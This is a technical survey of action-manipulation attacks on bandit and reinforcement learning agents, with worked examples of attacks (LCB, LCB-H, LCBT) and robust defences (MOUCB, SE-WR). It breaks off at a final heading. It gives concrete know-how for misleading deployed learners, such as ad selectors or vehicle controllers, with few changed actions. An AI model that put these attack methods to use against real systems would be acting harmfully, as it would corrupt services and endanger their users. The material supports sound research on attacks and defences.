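# Defending bandit and reinforcement learning agents against attackers who change their actions

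## Bandits, reinforcement learning and the attacker who changes actions

In an action manipulation attack, someone replaces the action a learning agent has picked before it reaches the environment. For example, a website might use a learning algorithm to decide which of ten ads to show. The algorithm picks ad 3, but an attacker with access to the link between the algorithm and the page displays ad 7 instead. The visitor does not click, and the algorithm records a failure for ad 3. The attacker has changed which ad the visitor saw but has not altered the click data. Liu and Lai (2021), in *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning*, give the more worrying example of an attacker who changes the brake force that a self-driving system has requested.

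In an action poisoning attack, as some papers call it, the attacker changes the action the agent picks before it reaches the environment. The agent's pick is the chosen action, and the one that reaches the environment is the executed action. A is the number of times the two differ, or an upper limit on that number. A small A is enough to make some standard algorithms settle on whatever action the attacker prefers. Researchers have developed algorithms that learn or act well despite the attack, but each relies on an assumption about what the attacker cannot do.

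### Bandits and the UCB rule

The ad problem is an example of a multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler in front of a row of slot machines. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) calls the basic version the stochastic bandit. It has K actions, or arms, and T rounds. Each arm a has a fixed reward distribution with a mean μ(a) that the agent does not know. In each round the agent chooses one arm and receives a reward between 0 and 1, drawn independently from that arm's distribution. It does not see the rewards the other arms would have given, so it has to spend some rounds trying arms that may turn out to be poor.

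Write μ* for the mean of the best arm. The gap of arm a is Δ(a) = μ* − μ(a), and the regret after T rounds is the reward lost compared with always playing the best arm:

R(T) = μ*·T − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)]

where a₁, a₂ and so on are the arms chosen. Choosing an arm with a gap of 0.1 a thousand times costs 100 units of regret. An agent that never learns has regret proportional to T (linear regret). For an agent that does learn, regret grows more slowly than T, and the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

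The best-known way to achieve this is the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, gave the standard form, UCB1. The agent tries every arm once. After that, in round t, it chooses the arm with the largest value of

average recorded reward of a + √(2 ln t / n(a))

where n(a) counts how often the agent has chosen arm a so far. The square root is the confidence radius, a margin around the average within which the true mean lies with high probability. An arm can score well because it has paid well or because the agent has hardly tried it, and either is a good reason to choose it. As n(a) grows the margin shrinks, and a poor arm loses its benefit of the doubt.

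Auer and colleagues proved that UCB1 chooses an arm with gap Δ at most 8 ln T / Δ² times on average, plus a constant smaller than 5. For a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, that is about 11,000 choices, or roughly one round in ninety. Total regret therefore grows only logarithmically with T. *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Lai, 2020) uses a closely related algorithm with the margin 3σ√(ln t / n(a)), which suits unbounded rewards whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

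All of this holds only if the n(a) rewards recorded for arm a came from arm a. When an attacker makes some of them come from other arms, the margin still shrinks at the same rate, but around the wrong value.

### States, policies and values

In a bandit, an action does not affect the agent's later options. Reinforcement learning also covers problems where it does, usually modeled as a Markov decision process (MDP). When the agent takes action a in state s, it receives a reward with mean R(s,a), and the environment moves to state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). In the episodic version, each episode lasts H steps, and then a new one begins. Rewards and transition probabilities may differ from step to step, so they have a subscript h below to mark the step.

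A policy π is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Its value function V_h^π(s) is the total reward the agent can expect from step h to the end of the episode if it is in state s and follows π. The Q-function Q_h^π(s,a) is the same expectation when the agent first takes action a and only then follows π. The Bellman equation links them:

Q_h^π(s,a) = R_h(s,a) + the expected value of V_{h+1}^π(s′)

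An optimal policy has the highest value in every state, and its value function is written V*. In reinforcement learning, regret is the difference V*₁ − V₁^π at the starting state, summed over all episodes, where π is the policy the agent followed in each episode. Some papers replace the fixed horizon H with a discount factor γ below 1, so that a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ. A bandit is the special case with one state and one step per episode.

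### The interception

With the attacker in place, a single round or step runs as follows.

1. The agent chooses an action a.
2. The attacker sees a and either lets it through or replaces it with another action a′.
3. The environment receives the executed action and draws the reward from that action's distribution. In an MDP it also draws the next state accordingly.
4. The agent receives the reward, and the next state if there is one, and records both under a.

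The last step causes the lasting damage. Suppose visitors click on ad 3 in 5% of showings and on ad 7 in 1%. If the attacker shows ad 7 in half of the rounds in which the agent chose ad 3, the agent still records the results under ad 3. The recorded rate for ad 3 settles near 3%, and an ad that the attacker leaves alone, with a rate of 4%, now looks better. The attacker knows which ad ran each time, so it can estimate every click rate correctly. According to Liu and Lai, the attack exploits this difference in information.

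An attacker could also interfere elsewhere in the loop. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lists four places, in the order they occur within a step: the environment's state, the agent's observation, the action and the reward. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) similarly sorts earlier work on bandits into attacks on rewards, actions and context (the information about the current user or situation that some bandit agents see before choosing). A false observation or context misleads the agent before it chooses, but the environment still carries out the action the agent chose.

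Attacks on rewards are the most similar to attacks on actions, and the most studied. In a reward attack, the attacker replaces the reward with a number of their choice. The size of the attack is usually measured by the total reward change C, the sum of the absolute differences between true and reported rewards. An attacker who changes actions has less control, because they can deliver only rewards that some real action produces. The average reward recorded for any arm therefore tends towards a weighted average of the arms' true means, which cannot be below the worst arm's mean or above the best arm's.

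Under this restriction, the attack can fail. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a two-step example with bounded rewards, in which the attacker wants the agent to keep taking an action with a reward of 0.25 per step, or 0.5 in total. A rival policy that starts with the other action gets a total of 1.6 if the attacker leaves that action alone, and 0.5 if the attacker replaces it with the target action. The target policy never gets more than the rival, so a learner has no reason to settle on it. The attacker could avoid this by changing the target action too, but would then have to interfere at nearly every step once the agent was choosing that action.

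It is easier to treat an attack on actions as an attack on rewards than the reverse. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, swapping one arm for another changes that round's reward by at most 1. An attacker on rewards can therefore reproduce the effect of changing A actions in a bandit with C no larger than A. A defence against changed rewards can then also work against changed actions, provided it tolerates an attacker who has already seen the agent's choice.

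### Timing and information

That proviso matters because much of the literature on robust bandits assumes a weaker adversary, one that corrupts the rewards before the agent chooses an arm. In the protocol of *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018), the agent sets a probability for each arm, the adversary corrupts the rewards, and then the agent draws an arm. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) likewise lets the corruption depend on the agent's past choices but not on the current one. Randomness protects the agent against this kind of adversary, which has to guess which arm the agent will draw.

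An attacker who acts after the agent chooses already knows the action. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) compares how much corruption is needed to make the best arm look bad. An adversary who moves first must corrupt that arm's reward in all T rounds, while one who moves second needs to corrupt it only in the rounds when the agent chooses the arm, and depending on the algorithm there may be only O(log T) of these. For environments with states, *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) likewise treats the adversary who has seen the agent's current action or policy as the harder case, with larger regret expected. The interceptor described above sees the chosen action, so it is the stronger kind of adversary, and a defence that works by randomising cannot be carried over directly.

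Attacks during learning also differ from attacks after deployment. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call these the training phase and the inference phase. During learning, changed actions corrupt the agent's records, and the attacker usually wants the agent to adopt a target arm or policy. Once the policy is fixed, there are no records left to corrupt, so the harm comes from the bad actions themselves. The defender then needs a policy that loses as little reward as possible when some of its actions are changed. Bandit algorithms never stop learning, so for them the two phases overlap. McMahan and colleagues observe that earlier studies of action attacks mostly concern training.

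In the interception above, the agent never finds out which action the environment executed. Often it could, since a robot may have a sensor on its joints and a website may log the ad it displayed. Executed and chosen actions can also differ without an attack. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) considers human supervisors who override a dangerous move and actuators that wear out. If the agent attributes each reward to the executed action, its data are accurate again, although what it then learns to do depends on the algorithm.

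### Limits on the attacker

Without some limit on the attacker there is little to prove, and the choice of limit shapes the whole defence. The literature offers these:

- A total count. The attacker changes at most A actions over the entire run. The limit may be known, meaning that the algorithm receives an upper bound on A before it starts, or unknown. A need not be a constant and may grow with T. Work on changed rewards caps C in the same way.
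- A probability per step. At each step the environment executes the adversary's action with replacement probability ρ, and the agent's otherwise. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, relate this to abrupt disturbances such as a sudden push on a robot. There is no cap on the total, which comes to about ρT changes in T steps.
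- A size per step. Where actions are continuous quantities such as motor torques, the attacker may interfere at every step but can shift each component by no more than ε. Tessler and colleagues express the limit as a mixture: the executed action is (1 − w) times the agent's action plus w times the adversary's. If components run from −1 to 1, this shifts each of them by at most 2w. They liken it to a constant interfering force, such as the extra weight of a robot that is heavier than its model.
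- A set of feasible substitutions. McMahan and colleagues give the attacker a list of permitted replacements for each action, which may depend on the state and the observation. Replacements that are physically impossible or too likely to raise suspicion are not on it. A size limit is one way of drawing up such a list.
- No limit at all.

Liu and Lai hold that no robust scheme is possible if the attacker can change any number of actions. This is true for an agent that cannot see the executed actions, because the attacker could swap arms 1 and 2 in every round. The agent's records would then look exactly as they would in a bandit with no attacker where the two arms had traded places, and no analysis of the rewards could distinguish the two situations. To distinguish them, the agent needs another source of information, such as sight of the executed action.

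### Counting regret by chosen or executed actions

The permanent swap also makes regret ambiguous. Suppose arm 1 is the best, but the agent learns to choose arm 2 and the attacker changes each of those choices to arm 1. The agent's regret per round is the gap between the two arms if it is computed from the chosen actions, and zero if it is computed from the executed actions.

Papers differ on whether regret counts the arms the agent chooses or the arms that are executed. Wang and colleagues apply the textbook formula to the agent's choices, which measures how well the agent has learned. Liu and Lai count the rewards the agent receives, which come from the executed arms. In a bandit with rewards between 0 and 1, the choice of definition rarely matters much. The two definitions agree in every round without an attack and differ by at most 1 in each attacked round, so over the whole run they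 differ by at most A, the number of attacked rounds. A guarantee that already contains a term proportional to A therefore holds under either definition, with a slightly larger constant after conversion.

The difference can be larger when the environment has states. Changing one action may send the agent to a state from which it earns no reward for the rest of the episode, so the two counts can differ by up to H for every episode the attacker attacks.

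## How a small number of changed actions misleads a standard learner

UCB is efficient because it spends few rounds on arms that look poor, but this also lets an attacker mislead it by changing few actions. To make the agent settle on a target arm, the attacker needs to interfere only when the agent chooses a different arm, which happens rarely once the attack has made the other arms look poor.

### An attacker who knows the means

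Liu and Lai's 2020 bandit paper describes the obvious attack for an attacker who knows the mean of every arm. The attacker does nothing when the agent chooses the target arm, and executes the worst arm when the agent chooses any other. To the agent, the target has its true mean and every other arm appears to have the mean of the worst one, so the target looks best unless it is itself the worst arm. An algorithm with logarithmic regret will then choose the target in all but O(log T) rounds, meaning that the number of exceptions grows no faster than a constant times log T. The attacker acts only in those rounds, so the number of changed actions is also O(log T).

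In one example, an agent chooses among three arms with means 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 for a million rounds, with rewards between 0 and 1. The attacker's target is arm 2. The agent uses the UCB rule with margin 3σ√(ln t / n), and σ = 0.5 covers any reward in that range. Without an attack, the agent chooses arm 2 only about 190 times before that arm's margin falls below 0.4, the gap between the means of arms 1 and 2.

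With the attack, every choice of arm 1 brings a reward from arm 3, so the recorded average of arm 1 settles near 0.2. The record of arm 2 is accurate, and after many rounds its margin is negligible. Since ln 1,000,000 is about 13.8, the agent returns to arm 1 only while

0.2 + 1.5·√(13.8 / n) > 0.5

and this stops being true at n = 345. The agent also tries arm 3 about 345 times, but the attacker has nothing to change in those rounds. About 345 changed actions, or 0.035% of the total, therefore move the agent from the best arm to arm 2 for more than 999,000 rounds. Counted by chosen arms, its regret is about 400,000. Without the attack it would have been about 120.

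The idea of leaving the target alone comes from earlier work on attacks that change rewards. In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) lower the other arms' rewards and do not raise the target's, because raising it would mean a change in almost every round. Their attacker can also succeed with less interference than one who changes actions. If the attacker knows T in advance, the total reward change can grow roughly as √(log T), and *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2020) proves that the total cannot grow more slowly in any successful attack on UCB's rewards. When rewards have no lower limit, one very low reward can ruin an arm's average at once, but an attacker who changes actions can at most give an arm the worst arm's rewards, and has to keep doing so.

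### An attacker who has to learn the means

In practice the attacker is unlikely to know the means. Liu and Lai show that this hardly matters, because the attacker can learn them while attacking. Their LCB attack (for lower confidence bound) leaves the first K rounds alone. After that, whenever the agent chooses a non-target arm, the attacker executes the arm j with the smallest value of

average reward of j − √( (2σ² / m(j)) · ln(π²K·m(j)² / 3δ) )

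where m(j) counts the executions of arm j, and δ is the probability that the attacker's bounds fail. This is the UCB rule upside down. An arm can score low because it has paid badly or because the attacker has seen little of it. The averages are correct because the attacker credits each reward to the executed arm.

The attacker will sometimes execute an arm that is not the worst by mistake. If arm j's mean is higher than the worst arm's by Δ, the attacker makes this mistake with arm j at most about (8σ²/Δ²)·ln(π²KT²/3δ) times. With δ = 0.05, the limit in the three-arm example is 134 times for arm 1 and 731 times for arm 2. The actual number for arm 2 should be far lower, because arm 2 is the target and the attacker gets plenty of data on it whenever the agent chooses it, since those choices are left unchanged.

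These mistakes make the other arms look better than the attacker wants, which delays the agent's move to the target, but the total number of changed actions is still O(log T). For the three-arm example, Liu and Lai's full bound is about 7,000 changed actions in a million rounds, and it holds with a probability of at least 90%. The number of changed actions rises with the noise in the rewards, and rises steeply as the target's mean gets closer to the worst arm's.

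Their simulation used ten arms with means from 0.1 to 1.0, normally distributed noise with σ = 0.1, and ten million rounds. The target was the second-worst arm (mean 0.2). Averaged over 20 runs, the attack made UCB choose this arm very often, and the number of changed actions grew logarithmically, as the theory predicts. By the same arithmetic as in the three-arm example, an attacker who knew the means would need about 145 changes for each of the eight better arms, or about 1,160 in total. In a separate simulation with a cap of 2,000 changes, UCB's regret still grew linearly.

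### When the target is the worst arm

The attack needs an arm with a lower average reward than the target. In the three-arm example, an attacker might want the agent to settle on arm 3. If the attacker executes arm 3 every time, all three records fall to about 0.2 and the agent has no reason to prefer any arm. The agent then keeps spreading its choices across the three arms, and the attacker has to change about two thirds of them. The attacker could improve arm 3's record by executing arm 1 in its place, but would have to continue for as long as the agent kept choosing arm 3.

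Liu and Lai prove a limited version of this. An attacker who can make only O(log T) changes cannot make UCB pull the worst arm in more than T − O(Tᵃ) rounds, where the exponent a is below 9/(64K).

This guarantee is very weak. With ten arms the exponent is at most 0.0141, so over 10⁷ rounds Tᵃ is at most about 1.25. The theorem therefore does not exclude an attack that holds UCB to the worst arm in all but a few rounds. With an ordinary target, the LCB attack leaves on the order of ln T such exceptions, and, ignoring constants, Tᵃ does not overtake ln T until T reaches about 10¹⁸⁷.

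The weakness is probably in the proof rather than in UCB. The proof compares UCB's margin with a bound on the error in an arm's recorded average. This bound contains an extra factor of √K and is small enough only for arms that the agent has chosen fewer than about T^(9/64K) times, so the proof does not cover arms chosen more often. A tighter bound should show that UCB keeps giving every arm a fixed share of the rounds, since a logarithmic number of changes can barely move the average of an arm with millions of recorded rewards.

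### Environments with states

In an environment with states, the attacker wants the agent to adopt a target policy, π†. Liu and Lai's 2021 paper on reinforcement learning starts with an attack that works for any target. As in the previous section, the attacker permanently swaps two actions, here the optimal action and the target action in every state. The attacker has to make a change at nearly every step, and the agent's rewards do not fall.

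For a cheaper attack, Liu and Lai assume that the target action is never the worst available. In symbols, at every state s and step h,

V_h^†(s) > the smallest Q_h^†(s,a) over all actions a

where V† and Q† are the value function and Q-function of the target policy. "Worst" here takes the rest of the episode into account: it refers to the action that leaves the agent with the least total reward if it follows the target policy afterwards. The smallest difference between the two sides, over all states and steps, is Δ_min.

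An attacker who knows the environment can then copy the bandit attack and replace every non-target action with the worst action. In the environment the agent perceives, the target policy is optimal and each departure from it loses at least Δ_min. If the algorithm guarantees regret of at most R(T) over T steps, the agent departs from the target at most R(T)/Δ_min times on average, so the attacker changes at most that many actions on average. The attacker therefore needs fewer changes against an algorithm that learns better.

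The LCB-H attack requires no knowledge of the environment or the agent's algorithm. The attacker estimates Q† for every state, step and action, and uses lower confidence bounds to look for the worst action. To judge an action at step h, the attacker needs to see what happens when the target policy is followed for the rest of the episode, but an agent that has not yet learned the target policy rarely follows it. When the agent departs from the target policy, LCB-H executes the target action with probability 1 − 1/H and the action that currently looks worst with probability 1/H. The attacker corrects for this mixture with importance sampling, which gives more weight to episodes that stay on the target policy. Because the probability is set at 1/H, the weights never exceed e (about 2.72), which keeps the estimates from becoming too noisy.

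The price is a cost about H times higher, plus the cost of finding the worst actions. With probability at least 1 − 4p, the number of changed actions is at most

H·(R(T) + 2H²·√(R(T)·ln(1/p))) / Δ_min + 307·S·N·H⁴·ln(2SNT/p) / Δ_min²

for S states and N actions. R(T) must now bound the agent's dynamic regret, which compares it with the best policy for each separate episode, because the attacker's changing substitutions make the environment look unstable. For UCB-H, a form of Q-learning that adds confidence margins to its Q-values, Liu and Lai prove a logarithmic cost directly.

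They tested LCB-H against UCB-H and two other algorithms from the same family, in a grid world with ten states and five actions, over 10⁹ episodes of ten steps each. The number of changed actions again grew logarithmically and almost matched that of an attacker who knew the environment and used the same 1/H mixture. The proven bound is much looser. Mean rewards in the simulation ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, so Δ_min was at most 0.6, and the bound's second term alone exceeds the simulation's total of 10¹⁰ steps. The simulation is therefore better evidence than the bound of the danger at realistic scales.

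### Contexts and continuous actions

The same approach works when the agent sees a context before choosing. In a linear contextual bandit, the context is a list of numbers, and each arm's mean reward is a weighted sum of them. *Efficient Action Poisoning Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (Liu and Lai, 2021) assumes that all mean rewards are positive and that the target arm is not the worst in any context, though it need not be the best in any.

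When the learner picks an arm other than the target, the attacker randomly executes either the target or the worst arm. Always executing the worst arm would produce rewards that no single set of weights fits, because which arm is worst may change with the context. The attacker sets the probabilities so that every other arm's average reward appears to be a fixed percentage below the target's. Against LinUCB, which extends UCB to this setting, the attacker changes O(log² T) actions if it knows the weights and O(log³ T) if it has to estimate them. An attacker that estimates the weights must still know roughly how far the target is from being the worst arm.

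The experiments covered LinUCB and two other algorithms on synthetic data and on ratings of jokes and movies, with ten arms and 10⁶ rounds. On the movie data, LinUCB chose the target about 13,000 times without an attack and 887,000 times when the attacker had to learn the weights. Under this attack, all three algorithms chose the target in 83% to 97% of rounds across the three datasets.

With continuous actions, the attacker cannot try every possible replacement. Earlier attacks in this setting followed gradients through the agent's own model. *Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack, LCBT, that needs only the states, actions and rewards that pass between the agent and the environment. LCBT divides the action range into a tree of ever smaller intervals and keeps a lower confidence bound for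 each. It moves down the tree towards the interval that appears worst, and splits an interval once the statistical error is no larger than the interval itself. The attacker accepts any action within a set distance of the target action. As before, the best policy the attacker would accept must never take the worst action.

The cost bound adds a search cost to the agent's dynamic regret. This search cost grows with the number of episodes raised to a power below 1, which is 1/3 or 1/2 in the settings of the two main experiments. Luo and colleagues attacked three widely used deep learning algorithms, DDPG, PPO and TD3. After training under attack, PPO on a one-dimensional slider task and TD3 on a two-dimensional vehicle task chose an action acceptable to the attacker in more than 98% of test states. DDPG did so in 99% of states on the slider task but only 71% to 73% on the vehicle task, where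 even an attacker who knew the environment reached no more than 84%.

### Which policies an attacker can induce

In *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Rangi, Xu and colleagues prove that with rewards between 0 and 1, there is at least one environment and one target policy for which an attack that only changes actions fails. Their summary table calls such attacks infeasible, which sounds broader than the theorem and seems to contradict the results above.

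It also depends on two conditions. The attacker may change an action only when it differs from the target action. The attack counts as a success only if every policy that departs from the target policy at some state and step looks strictly worse from there on.

The proof uses the two-step example from the previous section, which has two states and two actions. Staying gives a reward of 0.25 in the first state and 0.6 in the second, and moving to the other state gives a reward of 1 from either. The target policy is always to stay. At the last step, staying is the worse action in both states. It is also worse at the first step for an agent that follows the target policy afterwards, because staying gives a total of 0.5 against 1.6 for moving in the first state, and 1.2 against 1.25 in the second. The target action is therefore the worst one in both states at both steps, and Liu and Lai's assumption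 excludes such a target.

The agreement extends beyond this example. Suppose the target action is the worst at some state and step, and a policy departs from the target policy only there. Whatever action the attacker executes at that point, the agent gets at least as much as it would from the target action. The agent then returns to the target policy, where the attacker may not interfere, so the departure never looks strictly worse. If the target action is never the worst, the known-environment attack makes every departure look strictly worse. Under the conditions of Rangi and colleagues, Liu and Lai's assumption is therefore necessary and sufficient for an attack on actions alone. With a single state and step, the assumption reduces to requiring that the target not be the worst arm.

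How much protection this gives depends on what the attacker wants. With ten states, ten steps and five actions, a randomly chosen policy has only about one chance in five billion (0.8 to the power 100) of avoiding the worst action everywhere, so an attacker who insists on one particular policy may well find that it breaks the condition somewhere. But an attacker who only wants to do damage can choose the second-worst action in every state, which meets the condition as long as no two actions tie for worst.

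An attacker who can also change rewards does not face this restriction. In the combined attack of Rangi and colleagues, which requires no knowledge of the environment, the attacker executes the target policy's action and reports a reward of 0 whenever the agent chooses a different action. The agent moves through the same states as under the target policy but appears to lose the reward for that step. The target policy then looks best even if it is the worst available, provided its true mean rewards are above zero.

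Over T episodes, this attack requires about √T changed actions and a total reward change of about √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. It needs more changes than the logarithmic attacks because Rangi and colleagues assume an agent whose regret grows as √T, and the number of departures follows the regret, not because it is less efficient. By their own bounds, Liu and Lai's attacks would also need at least on the order of √T changed actions if the agent's regret bound were of order √T.

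*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for which targets an attacker can achieve by changing only rewards. The test computes the largest margin by which the attacker could make the target action look better than every alternative without changing the target's own rewards. The attack is feasible with a sublinear amount of corruption only if this margin is positive. In the two-state example the margin is −0.1, because the attacker can cut the reward for moving to 0, but the agent still collects 0.6 in the second state, compared with 0.5 for staying with the target.

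An attacker faces more restrictions when several agents are learning, because each agent's best action depends on what the others do. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2023) shows that in some games, an attacker who changes only actions or only rewards cannot succeed with a sublinear amount of tampering, even if the attacker knows the whole game. This result covers attackers whose changes depend only on the current state and actions. An attacker who changes both actions and rewards can succeed with a sublinear amount of tampering without knowing the game in advance.

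## Bandit algorithms that know a limit on the number of changed actions

UCB almost stops choosing an arm after a few hundred poor results, and an attacker can cause that many. An agent that knows the attacker can change at most A actions can protect itself by trying an arm until its record is worse than A changes could explain. Liu and Lai used this idea in their 2020 bandit paper to build an algorithm called maximum offset UCB (MOUCB). It adds a third term to the UCB rule to cover the largest error that A changes could have caused in an arm's average.

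### Deriving the MOUCB index

Suppose the agent has chosen arm a N times, and let D be the difference in mean between the best arm and the worst. At most A of the N rewards came from other arms, and the mean of any other arm is within D of μ(a). The attack can therefore shift the expected value of arm a's average by at most

A·D / N

in either direction, whatever strategy the attacker follows.

Noise adds a further error. With probability at least 1 − δ, every recorded average stays within

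β(N) = σ·√( (2K/N) · ln(π²N² / 3δ) )

of its expected value under attack. This margin is about √K times wider than it would be without an attacker, because the rewards recorded for one arm may come from any of the K arms. The proof bounds the noise from each source separately and adds up the results. Together, the two margins give an upper bound on the true mean:

μ(a) ≤ recorded average of a + β(N) + A·D / N

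The agent does not know D, and cannot simply read it off its records. If it had chosen every arm only A times, the attacker could have executed the worst arm each time the agent chose the best one, and the two records would look the same. MOUCB therefore starts by choosing every arm 2A times. Suppose the attacker changes x choices of the best arm and y choices of the worst, where x + y is at most A. The expected difference between the two records is then at least

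D − (x + y)·D / 2A ≥ D/2

so at least half of the true difference survives. Let S be the largest difference between any two arms' averages, plus the noise margins of both arms. Then D is at most 2S, and the agent can calculate S. After the first 2AK rounds, MOUCB chooses the arm with the largest value of

recorded average of a + β(N(a)) + (2A / N(a))·S

The noise margin shrinks roughly as 1/√N and the attack term as 1/N, so the attack term becomes the smaller of the two for an arm with a long record. Liu and Lai prove that 2S is at most 2D plus 8β(2A), so the estimate of D cannot be far too high, and the attack term stays in proportion to the real threat.

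In the earlier three-arm example, with means of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, about 345 changes were enough to turn UCB away from the best arm. If A is 400, MOUCB chooses that arm at least 800 times. Even if the attacker executes the worst arm in 400 of those rounds, the best arm's average is about 0.55. It then rises with every further choice because the attacker has no changes left.

### The regret guarantee

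For δ up to 1/3 and T of at least 2AK, Liu and Lai's theorem limits the regret, with probability at least 1 − δ, to the sum over all arms except the best of the larger of these two quantities:

- 8σ²K·ln(π²T²/3δ) / Δ(a)
- A·( Δ(a) + 2D + 8σ·√( (K/A)·ln(4π²A²/3δ) ) )

The constants in the theorem are somewhat too small. The last step of the proof bounds the gap Δ(a) by a sum of two terms and concludes that one of them must be at least Δ(a), but the bound only implies that one is at least Δ(a)/2. Correcting this multiplies the first quantity by 4 and the second by 2. The proof also counts chosen arms, and counting executed arms instead adds at most A·D. Neither correction changes the order of the bound.

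For a fixed number of arms and fixed gaps, regret is therefore of order max(log T, A). If the attacker can make only O(log T) changes, which is enough to give UCB linear regret, MOUCB's regret remains logarithmic. For larger A, its regret grows in proportion to A. The second quantity does not contain 1/Δ(a), so the protection adds no more regret for a nearly optimal arm than for a poor one. The agent has to choose the nearly optimal arm more often before ruling it out, but loses less each time.

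### What the protection costs

Liu and Lai tested MOUCB on ten arms with means from 0.1 to 1.0, over ten million rounds and 20 runs. The attacker wanted the agent to settle on an arm with a mean of 0.6. The attacker could change at most 2,000 actions, and MOUCB's limit was set to A = 3,000. Against both the LCB attack and an attacker who knew the means, MOUCB chose the best arm almost as often as UCB did without an attack.

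The opening phase takes 2 × 3,000 × 10 = 60,000 rounds, in which the agent chooses each arm 6,000 times. The gaps of the nine worse arms add up to 4.5, so the agent loses about 27,000 in reward in this phase alone. The attacker's 2,000 changes could directly reduce the reward by at most 2,000 × 0.9 = 1,800.

The agent keeps losing reward after the opening phase because the attack term keeps drawing it back to the worse arms. If D is 0.9 and we ignore noise, the agent stops choosing an arm with gap Δ only when 2A·D/N falls below Δ. This takes 5,400/Δ choices, so the agent loses 5,400 in reward on each such arm, regardless of the gap. The total for nine arms is about 48,600, including the opening phase, and noise adds a little more. The theorem's bound is about 68,000 as printed, or 136,000 with the corrected constants.

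With the same noise level as in the attack simulations (σ = 0.1), UCB without an attack would lose only about 40. MOUCB loses far more, but this hardly shows in a count of how often each algorithm chose the best arm, because MOUCB chooses other arms in only about 150,000 of its ten million rounds. An unprotected UCB agent that has settled on the target arm loses 0.4 per round, or about four million over the run, and MOUCB loses a little over 1% of that.

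### Eliminating arms with a wider margin

Wang and colleagues study a closely related algorithm, successive elimination with a wider confidence radius (SE-WR), for attacks that change rewards. It keeps a list of candidate arms and chooses each of them once per pass. After each pass it removes every arm whose average is below the highest average by more than

2·( √( ln(2KT/δ) / N ) + C/N )

where N is the number of times it has chosen each remaining arm and C is the known limit on the total reward change. The C/N term has the same purpose as the attack term in MOUCB: a total change of C cannot move the average of N rewards by more than C/N. With C = 0 this is ordinary successive elimination.

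The 2018 paper *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* first proposed the method for a weaker attacker, who acts before the agent chooses an action. SE-WR also withstands an attacker who sees the choice first, because it does not rely on randomness and its margin covers every way the attacker can use C.

Wang and colleagues also tightened the analysis. They show that SE-WR removes an arm with gap Δ once it has chosen each candidate about

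64·ln(2KT/δ) / Δ² + 8C/Δ

times. Multiplying by Δ gives the reward lost on that arm, so the attack adds at most 8C per arm, and the total regret is of order

(sum of log T / Δ(a) over the worse arms) + KC

The 2018 analysis required a number of choices proportional to C/Δ², which made the loss proportional to C/Δ. With its constants, an arm with a gap of 0.1 could add 640C to the loss instead of 8C.

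When two arms are almost equally good, the log T / Δ term becomes very large. The variant SE-WR-Stop avoids this by ending the eliminations after a set number of passes and playing the remaining arms equally often. Its regret is of order √(KT log T) + KC, whatever the gaps. A different stopping point gives √(KT(log T + C)). Both bounds are useful only while KC is below T, and in that range √(KTC) is larger than KC, so the second bound is no better than the first. The second version matters mainly as a component of algorithms that are not given C.

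The experiments used ten arms with means from 0.9 down to 0.45, 200,000 rounds and reward attacks with C up to 9,000. Wang and colleagues report that SE-WR kept its regret sublinear while the older methods did poorly. This is hard to reconcile with the elimination rule as published. With C = 9,000, the rule still requires a difference of more than 0.9 between two arms' averages after each arm has been played 20,000 times, which uses up the whole run. The largest gap between the true means is 0.45, and the attacker can add at most 0.45 to the difference between two averages, so the rule would remove no arm. The agent would play all ten equally, and its regret would be about 45,000. The experiments may have used a narrower margin than the theory. With the published margin, and ignoring noise, SE-WR starts to remove arms within T rounds only if C is below about T/(2K) times the largest gap,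 which is 4,500 here.

### From changed rewards to changed actions

Wang and colleagues prove their guarantee only for changed rewards. A short derivation that is not in their paper extends it to changed actions.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an attacker who changes rewards can reproduce the effect of A changed actions with a total reward change of at most A. Whenever the action attacker would execute arm j instead of the chosen arm, the reward attacker leaves the action unchanged, draws a number from arm j's reward distribution and reports it as the reward. The agent receives the same rewards with the same probabilities under both attacks, so it behaves the same way.

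SE-WR's guarantee covers every reward attacker with a total of at most C, including this imitator. Setting C = A therefore gives regret of order

(sum of log T / Δ(a) over the worse arms) + KA

against changed actions. Liu and Lai wrote in 2020 that the existing defences against changed rewards did not apply to changed actions. For rewards in a known range this was too pessimistic, since the elimination method with a known limit had appeared two years earlier.

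The derivation fails if rewards are unbounded, because a single substitution could then change a reward by any amount. But if the noise has the same distribution in every arm, as in Liu and Lai's simulation, the imitator only needs to shift the reward by the difference between the two arms' means, which is at most D. C = A·D is then enough, provided the noise margin suits unbounded rewards.

With this value of C, the two algorithms are very similar. Ignoring noise, SE-WR removes an arm when 2C/N falls below the arm's gap, and MOUCB stops choosing an arm when 2A·D/N does, so both drop it after the same number of choices. SE-WR has the better guarantee when there are few attacks, because its log T term lacks the factor K in MOUCB's. But SE-WR must be given the range of the rewards (or of their means), which MOUCB estimates from its records.

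### Why the cost grows with the number of arms

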